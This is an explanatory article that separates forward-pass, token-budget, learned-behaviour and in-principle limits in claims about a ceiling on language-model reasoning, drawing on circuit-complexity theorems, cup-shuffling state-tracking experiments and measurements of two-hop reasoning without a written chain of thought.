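# Forward-pass, token-budget and in-principle limits in claims about a ceiling on language model reasoning

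## What is a ceiling claim, and which different limits can it be about?

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and researchers have long disagreed about how far such models can reason. A ceiling claim is a statement that they cannot reason correctly beyond some depth, length or complexity. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent example. It tested large reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on nine kinds of task at rising levels of complexity, and reported an "abrupt, task-dependent collapse" past a certain point. It concluded that bigger token budgets, longer reasoning or larger models would not on their own produce algorithmic skill that scales.

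Whether a claim like this is right depends largely on why the models failed. A model may have had to answer without any working, run out of room to write its working, or made a mistake that another model would not have made. The problem may also be impossible to solve with any amount of working. These failures all look alike on a chart of accuracy against problem size, where the line starts high and drops. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how models generate text.

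### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines these as the model's smallest units, which can be whole words, parts of words or smaller pieces. Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this design as a fixed stack of layers. An input stage first turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step then lets every position in the text draw in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one token.

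The number of layers does not depend on the question. A prompt ten times as long gives each layer ten times as many positions to process, mostly in parallel, but it doesn't add any layers. Within one forward pass, all the serial steps, meaning steps that cannot start until the previous one has finished, therefore have to fit into that fixed number of layers.

The software generates longer text by running the network in a loop. It appends each new token to the text and runs the whole network again on the result. If F stands for one forward pass plus the choice of a token, and the prompt is w₁…wₙ, then the first new token is wₙ₊₁ = F(w₁…wₙ), the second is wₙ₊₂ = F(w₁…wₙ₊₁), and so on until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a limit.

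A chain of thought is a run of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer and can read back. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes how a Google team showed in 2022 that asking for step-by-step solutions let models solve problems that had seemed beyond them. A chain of thought is useful because every later forward pass takes the intermediate results already written as input and can use all of the model's layers for the next step. The number of serial steps can then grow with the number of tokens.

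Many current models routinely write such a chain, and their developers often hide it. OpenAI calls the hidden part reasoning tokens and says an answer usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of them. Its GPT-6.2 Astra model rejects any request that sets the reasoning effort to "none". Outside researchers therefore cannot use that setting to see what the model would answer without a chain, which makes it harder to measure a single forward pass in the newest systems.

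### How much room a model has

The context window is all the text a model can take into account while it writes, including its own output. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, it covers the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the chain of thought and the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens but can write at most 128,000 in one request. The specification sheet for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists nearly the same limits, 1,050,000 and 128,000. A model stops when it reaches this output cap, which users can set lower, even if it hasn't finished. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible answer appears. A grader who sees only the empty answer will mark it as a failure.

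The token budget is the most tokens a model may write or hold in its context window for one task, whichever limit it reaches first. The effective limit can be higher or lower than the stated one. Anthropic's compaction feature summarises earlier parts of a conversation so that work can continue past the window. But accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, so the last hundred thousand tokens may be less useful than the first.

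Tool calls make a model's resources even harder to measure. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a set format, for example to search the web or run a short program. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the context window as more tokens. A model with access to a programming tool can write ten lines of code that execute a million steps, and none of those steps uses tokens. So the same model has very different resources with and without tools, even under the same output cap.

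### Four kinds of limit

A forward-pass limit is a limit on what a model can work out without writing intermediate steps. Researchers can find it by requiring an immediate answer and get around it by letting the model write out those steps first.

A token-budget limit is a failure that occurs because the needed steps do not fit in the token budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolated this effect by rescoring outputs that six reasoning models had produced with a budget of up to 256,000 tokens, as if the budget had been smaller, at several sizes from 32,000 tokens down to 1,000. The models and their reasoning were the same, but accuracy fell substantially as the budget shrank. It fell less for models that reasoned concisely. The method probably overstates the loss somewhat, since a model that knew its budget might have written less. *Accuracy Hides How Language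 Models Fail* (2026) counted breakdowns under an output cap separately from wrong answers. On mathematics problems, 5 of 300 outputs from two DeepSeek models broke down this way, and a larger cap removed all five breakdowns.

The token budget differs from inference compute, which is all the computation spent on one task after training. Longer chains, repeated attempts and teams of agents all use more inference compute. OpenAI sells extra inference compute as a "pro" mode. Ten separate attempts of 64,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one chain of 640,000, but none of the ten can carry out a serial procedure that takes 100,000 tokens to write down. Repeated attempts help when the model sometimes succeeds and there is a way to identify the successful attempt. If a task doesn't fit in one attempt, more attempts help only if each continues from the unfinished state of the previous one, which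 in effect increases the token budget for the task.

A learned-behaviour limit is a failure of a particular trained model on a task that its architecture and token budget would allow. The failure can be random or systematic. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) start from the known result that a transformer with a chain of thought and suitable parameters can imitate any Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer. Training may not find those parameters. When the researchers trained transformers on written-out solutions to three tasks, including a shuffling task, the models did not generalise the method to problems longer than those in training, though changing the format of the written steps helped.

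An in-principle limit is one that no added steps, memory or training could remove. The textbook example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No procedure can do this correctly for every program.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) divides failures differently. It has a category of "fundamental" failures, which it describes as usually intrinsic to the architecture and as appearing across many tasks. Breadth is weak evidence that the architecture is the cause. Today's models also share much of their training data and most of their training methods, so a failure common to all of them could come from any of these. "Intrinsic to the architecture" could also mean either a forward-pass limit, which disappears when the model writes its steps down, or a far more serious limit.

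People have the same kinds of limits. Most adults cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, unless they run out of space or forget a carry. We do not conclude from these failures that humans are incapable of long multiplication.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone makes n swaps, each exchanging the cups in two named positions, and the model must say where each cup ends up. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a version with balls, and *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes the resemblance to the shell game. There are 120 possible final arrangements, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

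If the model has to answer at once, it must combine all n swaps inside one forward pass. It can't simply tally them, because order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from the same two swaps in reverse. Merrill and colleagues explain that, with five cups, the general problem lies outside TC0 (roughly, what circuits of fixed depth can compute) if a widely held conjecture is true, so the number of layers would have to grow with n. A fixed number of layers can still do a good deal. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers that they had trained on shuffles of this sort. The layers combined neighbouring shuffles into their joint effect, then combined those results, so the number of shuffles covered doubled with each layer, from two to four to eight. Requiring an immediate answer tests how far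 a given model can get with this in one forward pass.

If the model writes the five positions after every swap, each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so each forward pass has little to do. At about 10 tokens a line, a budget of 64,000 tokens covers about 6,400 swaps. At 7,000 swaps the model fails however good it is, because of a token-budget limit. Raising the budget to 128,000 tokens would raise that limit to about 12,800 swaps. The figures of 10 tokens a line and 64,000 tokens come from *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), part of a dispute over whether output limits explained the failure of reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle.

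The figure of 10 tokens a line is rough. *Lost in Context* (2026) counted about 13 tokens for one written Tower of Hanoi move in most models but about 25 in Claude models, which split text into tokens differently. At 25 tokens a line, the same 64,000 tokens would cover 2,560 swaps, and any thinking between the lines would lower that number further. But a model that can reliably combine two swaps in a single pass could write down only every second arrangement and cover nearly twice as many swaps, so a better forward pass also lets a model do more within the same budget. Test designers can keep the budget from affecting results by leaving a wide margin. For models with a cap of 32,000 tokens, *BeyondBench* (2025) stops at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, where the solution takes about 3,060 tokens, and leaves the rest for thinking.

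Suppose instead that the model writes a wrong line at swap 40, after using about 400 of its 64,000 tokens. The line required copying five labels with two of them exchanged, which the model had just done correctly 39 times. Neither the forward pass nor the token budget prevented a correct line, so this is a learned-behaviour failure. Because swaps are reversible, two different arrangements stay different when the same swaps are applied to both, so the final answer will be wrong even if the model makes every later swap correctly.

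Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested almost exactly this, with four lettered boxes instead of five cups. Xin replaced one line of a partly written solution with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, after its full training, gave the wrong answer that followed from the false line in 99.6% of cases. No model in the study returned to the true sequence more than 6% of the time.

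No in-principle limit applies to the cups. The procedure is simple, it always works, and the arrangement to remember is five labels long whether n is 10 or 10 million.

### The full form of a ceiling claim

A complete ceiling claim has five terms: the system, its resources, the family of tasks, the required reliability, and the size beyond which the system fails. Xin's measurements show how much each term matters. The models received three worked examples and then 300 problems at each length, from 2 to 24 swaps. In one condition they had to give only the answer, and in the other they wrote the full arrangement after every swap. With four boxes, guessing succeeds about 4% of the time. The table gives the share of correct final answers for five of the models, all in versions trained further after their initial training.

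| Model | At once, 2 swaps | At once, 4 to 24 swaps | Arrangements written out, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 58% | 4% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 43% | 5% | 98% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 45% | 5% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 27% | 4% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7% | 3% | 3% |

A true ceiling claim can become false if it omits the model's resources or the size of the problem. For example, the largest Qwen3 model does no better than chance on four or more swaps when it writes nothing down. TheNOTE about writing matters because the same model is almost perfect at 24 swaps when it writes, so "the largest Qwen3 model cannot follow four swaps" is false. The claim also needs the number of swaps, since "the model cannot track boxes without writing" is false at two swaps.

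The system matters just as much. When models write everything out, one is nearly perfect at 24 swaps and another does no better than guessing, so "language models can't track 24 swaps" describes only the model the researcher chose. Xin's models were all small open-weight ones, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about the largest current systems. Whether a model passes also depends on the reliability required. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 69%, which is enough if the bar is half of the problems but not if it is nine in ten.

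The family of tasks is the term people are most likely to wrongly think they have stated. In early trials Xin used five boxes without labels, and all the small models got nearly every step wrong. With four boxes, labelled positions and each swap restated on its line, some of them did well. Merrill and colleagues give a similar warning about chess. They proved that following a game is hard for a fixed stack of layers when each move is written as a starting square and a target square. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

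Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, considers blanket statements about what transformers can compute unhelpful unless they specify the resources. Boman adds that a proof about what an architecture can do doesn't establish what a trained model has learned, nor does a model's failure establish that its architecture is incapable. The collapse reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* is a finding about certain models on nine tasks under the conditions of the test. The paper's further conclusion, that more tokens or larger models would not be enough, no longer specifies the system or the resources. Supporting it would require evidence that the collapse points stay in place as the token budget and model size increase.

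## What has been proved about a single forward pass?

Most of the mathematics behind ceiling claims concerns a model that answers without a chain of thought. The central theorem compares one forward pass with a Boolean circuit, an idealised network of simple gates that work on bits. Other theorems measure how much information an attention step can carry from one part of a text to another. Both approaches prove limits, but neither shows how large a problem must be before a particular model will fail.

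### Why a stack of layers resembles a circuit

A circuit takes n bits and passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates, and the last gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them lie on the longest path between any input and the answer. Parallel hardware can't shorten that path, because each gate on it needs the output of the one before it. A single circuit handles only one input length, so complexity theorists work with families that contain one circuit for every n and study how fast size and depth grow with n.

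TC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with fixed depth and polynomial size when they may also use majority gates. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1, which lets a circuit count in a few levels. TC0 circuits are fairly capable, and can sort and multiply long numbers. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits can't determine whether a long string has more 1s than 0s.

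Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that theorists turn a transformer into a circuit by building a small circuit for each part of the network and joining these together. An attention step computes weighted averages over up to n positions, and majority gates can add n short numbers in a fixed number of levels. A feed-forward step works on one position at a time, so it needs only a small circuit of fixed depth, copied for each position. Each layer, and therefore the whole stack, has a fixed number of levels, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

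This translation works only if the numbers inside the network are short. The usual assumption is log precision, under which the network stores each number in at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input and c is a constant. With c = 1, a prompt of about a thousand tokens allows 10 bits per number and a prompt of about a million allows 20. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer, so they meet the condition if c is large enough. Theorists could assume a fixed number of bits instead, but then an attention step could not spread its weight evenly over arbitrarily long texts. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with a fixed number of bits, everything a single pass can compute falls into AC0, which makes the theory less useful for distinguishing kinds of transformer.

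Unlimited precision is unrealistic in the other direction. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that calculate with exact real numbers. On inputs that repeat a single symbol, such transformers can compute every function of the input's length, including functions that no computer program can compute, because one real number can hold an infinite amount of information. Even these transformers have limits, because for inputs of length n, the size of the largest set of inputs to which a given design can assign every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers grows no faster than n⁴, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

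### The TC0 theorem

Work on limits of this kind largely started with a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn on self-attention, the mechanism behind the attention step. Hahn studied parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Hahn assumed that the model's output changes smoothly with its inputs and that its internal values stay bounded, and proved that such a model can't compute parity at arbitrary lengths. This is because flipping one bit always changes the right answer but moves an average over n bits by only about 1/n. In a long enough string, the model's outputs for odd and even inputs become almost the same.

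Hahn's limit comes more from the smoothness assumption than from the fixed number of layers. Parity is in TC0, since majority gates can count. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a proof that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the vector at each position can grow polynomially with n, so such transformers can compute parity in a single pass.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision, answering without a chain of thought, can compute only functions in TC0. Later work mostly builds on this theorem, which needs no smoothness assumption. It holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot take a single pass beyond TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers process all positions of a text at once, which makes them practical to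 train at massive scale, and any other design parallel enough for such training will probably face similar limits.

### Following the cups in one pass

David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects, as following the five cups requires, is complete for NC1. This is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n. "Complete" means that the task belongs to NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into a cup-shuffling problem. If TC0's fixed-depth circuits could follow the cups for every number of swaps, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ. If the theorists are right, then for every transformer there is some number of swaps at which a single pass gets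 at least one sequence wrong.

One wrong sequence among trillions would hardly matter in practice. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger version, about average accuracy. It uses a long random sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Using a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, the paper concludes that once the sequence is long enough, a circuit of fixed depth does essentially no better than guessing, which succeeds once in 60 tries. This conclusion also depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, although the paper presents its general theorems as holding for every transformer. If TC0 equalled NC1, circuits of fixed depth would solve the task perfectly.

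With four cups or fewer instead of five, circuits of fixed depth can follow the cups through any number of swaps. The permutations break down into stages in which order makes no difference, and the circuits can handle each stage by counting. Xin's test used four boxes, and models that wrote nothing down were at chance from four swaps on. Their failure to answer in one pass does not follow from the TC0 theorem. The likelier explanation is that training never produced the right procedure.

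Taking a majority vote over many short attempts does not get around the theorem either. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a graph problem in which the model must say which of two points connects to a given starting point, so a random guess is right half the time. They proved that the accuracy of a majority vote stays close to one half on large graphs if each attempt writes only a fixed number of tokens, even if the number of votes grows as a power of the graph's size. This is because each attempt amounts to a TC0 circuit, and counting the votes adds one more level of majority gates, so the whole procedure is still in TC0. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, which is slightly safer than the assumption about cups because it would follow if TC0 and NC1 differ.

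Both assumptions are still unproved, and the field is a long way from proving them. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC0 might even equal PTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. AI systems have settled many other problems in complexity theory this year. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. A separation of TC0 from NC1 may still be closer than this suggests, because Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed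 in 2019 that slightly strengthening a known bound on the number of wires in a circuit would separate the two classes. Nobody had published such a bound by August 2026.

### How much information attention can carry

A different line of proof avoids these conjectures by counting bits. Suppose a text lists each employee's manager and then each manager's office, and the question is where Ana's manager sits. The answer is g(f(x)), where x is Ana, f assigns managers to employees and g assigns offices to managers. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou studied this task, called function composition, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). They considered a single transformer layer with H attention heads, the parallel units that each perform their own weighted averaging. If each list has n entries, the width is d and the precision is p bits, the layer must answer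 some questions wrongly whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The left side is the most information that the layer can gather from the list of offices. For each head, the final position receives d numbers for the weighted sum and one for the total weight, and each number takes p bits. The layer has to gather these bits before it has computed who Ana's manager is, so they would have to describe nearly the whole list. An arbitrary list of n offices takes n log₂ n bits to describe, and if the layer can't carry that many, information about some offices is lost.

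The limit is weak at realistic sizes. For a layer with 64 heads, each passing on 128 numbers of 16 bits, the left side is 132,096 bits, and the right side overtakes it at a little under 10,000 entries. Peng and colleagues also prove that the layer gets at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random questions wrong, where R is the shortfall in bits. With 20,000 entries this lower bound is about 18%, and it never exceeds a third. More importantly, the theorem covers only one layer. A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first can look up Ana's manager and the second can then look up that manager's office.

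Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the argument to deeper networks in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). They proved that for any fixed number of layers L, a transformer needs a width that grows as a power of n to compose L functions in sequence, while L + 1 layers can do it with far less width. The proof uses no unproved conjecture. It applies only to decoders, in which each position draws only on earlier positions, but these include the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that extending the bound to encoders, whose positions can also draw on later text, would imply new lower bounds for circuits that current techniques can't prove.

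This is probably the firmest theorem about a single pass through several layers, but it has almost no practical consequence for a large model. The exponent of n in the bound shrinks very quickly as layers are added, so a network with dozens of layers needs only a trivial width at any input length someone could supply. The theorem shows that no fixed depth is enough for compositions of every length, but not that 80 layers are too few for a question with five lookups.

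*Lost in Transmission* uses a more abstract model to predict how actual systems behave. Its bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, splits the input into an earlier and a later part. The later part can use only a few bits computed in advance from the earlier part and a few tokens that attention picks out from it. A problem is BAPO-easy if a fixed number of bits and tokens is enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if the number has to grow with the input. Graph reachability, the question of whether a path leads from one point to another, is BAPO-hard. In tests, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models succeeded on BAPO-easy tasks and failed even on relatively small BAPO-hard ones.

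That pattern is some evidence that the BAPO classification captures which problems are hard for trained models, but it doesn't show that the architecture made the failures unavoidable. A real attention step can draw on thousands of positions at once, so the narrow channel is a hypothesis about how well models use their attention after training. A small graph needs little bandwidth even if reachability in general needs a lot, so failures on small graphs fit the theory only if the effective channel is very narrow. Better training might widen it. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, well before the current generation of models. The limit applies to immediate answers, since the same paper proves that a chain of thought can turn any BAPO-hard problem into a BAPO-easy one.

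### Depth only has to grow slowly

The TC0 theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and an input that grows without limit. Real models, by contrast, have many layers and a context window that caps the input. For them, the rate at which the required depth grows with the input matters most, and for the cups it grows very slowly.

Each round of the pairwise combining that Li and colleagues found in trained transformers doubles the number of swaps covered, so eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can follow the cups for every n and can also solve graph connectivity. Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth, because a network of fixed depth stays inside TC0 even if its width grows as a power of n.

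Suppose, pessimistically, that each round took four layers. A network of 80 layers could then complete 20 rounds and cover about a million swaps, which is more than would fit in a context window of 1 million tokens. The theorem would still apply, and the network would fail for some larger n, but a problem of that size would not fit in the window. So even a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would not rule out a present-day model that solves, in a single pass, every cup problem that fits in its context window.

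Trained networks do much worse than this. He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the 60 rearrangements, giving them the correct running result at every position, and measured how far into a sequence a model could get without a chain of thought.

| Layers | Rearrangements followed in one pass | If each layer doubled the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
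| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

Going from two layers to four raised the reach from 8 to 30, close to the fourfold increase expected if reach doubled with every layer. Going from four layers to eight raised it only to 110, a little under fourfold, where doubling with every layer would have given a 16-fold increase. Three measurements can't establish a growth law, but they suggest that the deeper networks had not learned to use all of their layers efficiently. He and colleagues present the levelling-off as what the theory predicts, but the theory predicts only that some such point exists for each depth. The specific values come from training and measurement.

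*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), which used a different training method, reports that transformers with two and six layers, trained to compose permutations of five objects, were exactly right on at most 14.4% of sequences of length 40. That length was within their training range, and He and colleagues' eight-layer models could follow more than twice as many steps. The paper also tested a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly. With one run per symbol, its depth grows in step with the input, so the TC0 theorem no longer limits it. Although the looped transformer had enough depth, it did not learn to use it correctly. It was exactly right on 68.2% of sequences at length 40 and on none at length 1,000.

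Tasks that a circuit of fixed depth can solve show most clearly the difference between what is provably possible and what training finds. He and colleagues tested two such tasks. One is addition modulo 60, which works like adding minutes on a clock and requires only counting. The other is composing operations from a more complicated set of 60, which a circuit of fixed depth can still do perfectly. With 128 operations and no chain of thought, the small transformers kept full accuracy on addition but got only a quarter of the answers right on the more complicated task, because training had not found the circuit.

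The researchers then posed the tasks in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3% on the 60 rearrangements, even when it had to combine only four of them. The scores were equally low on the two tasks that the TC0 theorem doesn't rule out for a single pass, so the theorem doesn't explain why these models failed at four operations.

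## How much do trained models work out without writing anything down?

The theorems about a single forward pass allow far more than trained models manage, so an actual model's forward-pass limit has to be measured. Researchers often measure it with questions that need several fact lookups in sequence. To name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Each lookup is called a hop, and the intermediate answer, here John Lennon, is called the bridge entity. Models do well on such questions when they can write the bridge entity down. If they have to answer immediately, they must find it and use it within one forward pass.

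### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, argued that models generally can't combine two facts without writing anything down. Famous facts make a poor test, because a model asked who married the singer of *Imagine* may have seen the song and Yoko Ono mentioned together so often that it needs no intermediate step. The researchers therefore invented 693 chains of two facts: one fictional person is married to another, and that spouse was born in a certain city. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the single facts, in 30 wordings each. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 chains.

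The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the test set. The models had some success without a chain of thought when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. On real-world facts, nine leading models of the time failed completely on more than half of the question categories when they had to answer immediately.

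Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general capability for two-hop reasoning in a single pass, and suggested that the limitation might be fundamental. An experiment added in a revised version of the paper overturned the general claim. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts that linked fictional people to real things, for example that a certain person's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created that person's favourite language, which requires combining a synthetic fact with one the model had learned in its original training. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing anything down, compared with about 65% when they asked for the second fact directly. No text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so memorised associations can't explain the successes. In the revised version, the researchers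 accepted that models can do two-hop reasoning in a single pass, and removed the word "curse" from the title.

### Why two learned facts fail to combine

The original failure, in which the same model could use one synthetic fact but not two, likely happened because a transformer uses its layers in order. The second lookup can start only after the first has finished, so the second fact has to be available in the later layers. If training has stored it only in the early layers, the model can recall it when asked directly but can't use it for the second lookup.

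*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. The transformers answered new two-hop questions correctly if training had included other two-hop questions whose second fact came from the same group. They always failed if the second fact came from a group that had appeared in training only as single facts. The second facts in the 243 test chains of the two-hop curse experiment were also of this kind. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, measured how much information networks of different sizes can store. Its results are compatible with these findings and support the hypothesis that a transformer must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought, but only once if it can write one.

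Changes to training help, as we would expect if the storage of facts is the problem. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so that anything the network learned was available at both stages. The transformers became much better at the questions they had always failed. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) did not change the architecture, but added a trivial task to the training data in which each bridge entity maps to itself. This alone made two-hop answers possible in its synthetic setting.

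Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught full-sized language models a false fact, such as that a certain person is a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could repeat the new fact, but in the layers where the second lookup happens, from country to head of state, their internal state for "that person's country" was no closer to Japan than before. The second lookup worked but was receiving the wrong input. When Shi replaced that state with the one the original model has on reading the word "Japan", and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these questions rose to about 54%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how Shi had taught it the facts.

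Shi then added a term to the training objective that pushes the model's internal state towards the right one while it learns the fact. Llama 3 8B scored 49% with this term, up from 17% with ordinary fine-tuning, on the same kind of test where Balesni and colleagues had found 20%. It could be expected to reach at most 67%, its score when the question named the real entity directly. The number of layers was the same throughout, so the original shortfall was mostly a learned-behaviour limit. But Shi's tests always used a second fact from the model's original training, so they don't directly explain the complete failure with two synthetic facts.

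### Facts that models already know

Fine-tuned facts may be unusually hard to combine, but tests of ordinary knowledge have the opposite problem, because models can give answers that look like the result of reasoning but aren't. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops about real people, places and works. When the model had every individual fact right, it correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop ones. But when the researchers decoded its internal states on the four-hop questions it got right, the final answer typically became readable around layer 4, before the first bridge entity, which became readable around layer 5 or 6. If the model were working hop by hop, the bridge entity would appear first. Liu and colleagues think the model recalls many associated entities at once and then selects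 among them, which can give the right answer without following the chain.

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published measurements on a dataset designed to make such associations useless. Most of the questions require the model to work out a number and use it to find the answer. One asks for the state flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union matches the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod, but no ordinary text connects Pushkin with goldenrod. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge and badly posed questions can't explain much of the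 failure without writing.

The table shows the share of immediate answers that were correct. The filler is the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt put between the question and the answer. GPT-4's scores are the best it got across several ways of prompting.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
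| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. Newer models weren't always better, as Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. Scores also depended on which facts were used. On a set of better-known two-hop facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, gave it 20 worked examples of immediate answers, and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. The model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that this had seriously inflated the scores, noting that output was capped at 20 tokens and that Gemini, like the other models, failed on four hops.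 The unusual set-up could also have lowered the scores.

Greenblatt's results count against the idea that four hops need more serial steps than these models have layers for. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts, and Greenblatt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. So it has enough layers for four dependent lookups when it can find the facts in the prompt. Recalling a fact from the model's parameters may take more layers than finding it in the text. Shi found that in Qwen2.5-7B, the second lookup keeps drawing on the bridge entity until layer 24 of 28, which would leave few layers for a third.

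### Why meaningless tokens help

Putting filler before the answer, such as a count to 300, can help a language model identify a state flower. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* studied the effect on mathematics. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Numbers, rows of dots and lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder text) all worked about equally well, and so did repeating the problem five times.

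Filler probably helps by giving the model more parallel computation. A position can draw only on earlier text, so the computation at a question's first words can't use its last words. Filler positions come after the whole question, so they can use all of it. Three hundred filler positions give the network three hundred more places to look up facts or work out partial results, which the answer position can then collect through attention.

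Filler doesn't add serial depth. Whatever layer 40 computes at one filler position is available to later positions only from layer 41 up, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. Unlike the tokens in a chain of thought, filler tokens can't carry a result back to the first layer for the next pass, because the tester fixes them in advance.

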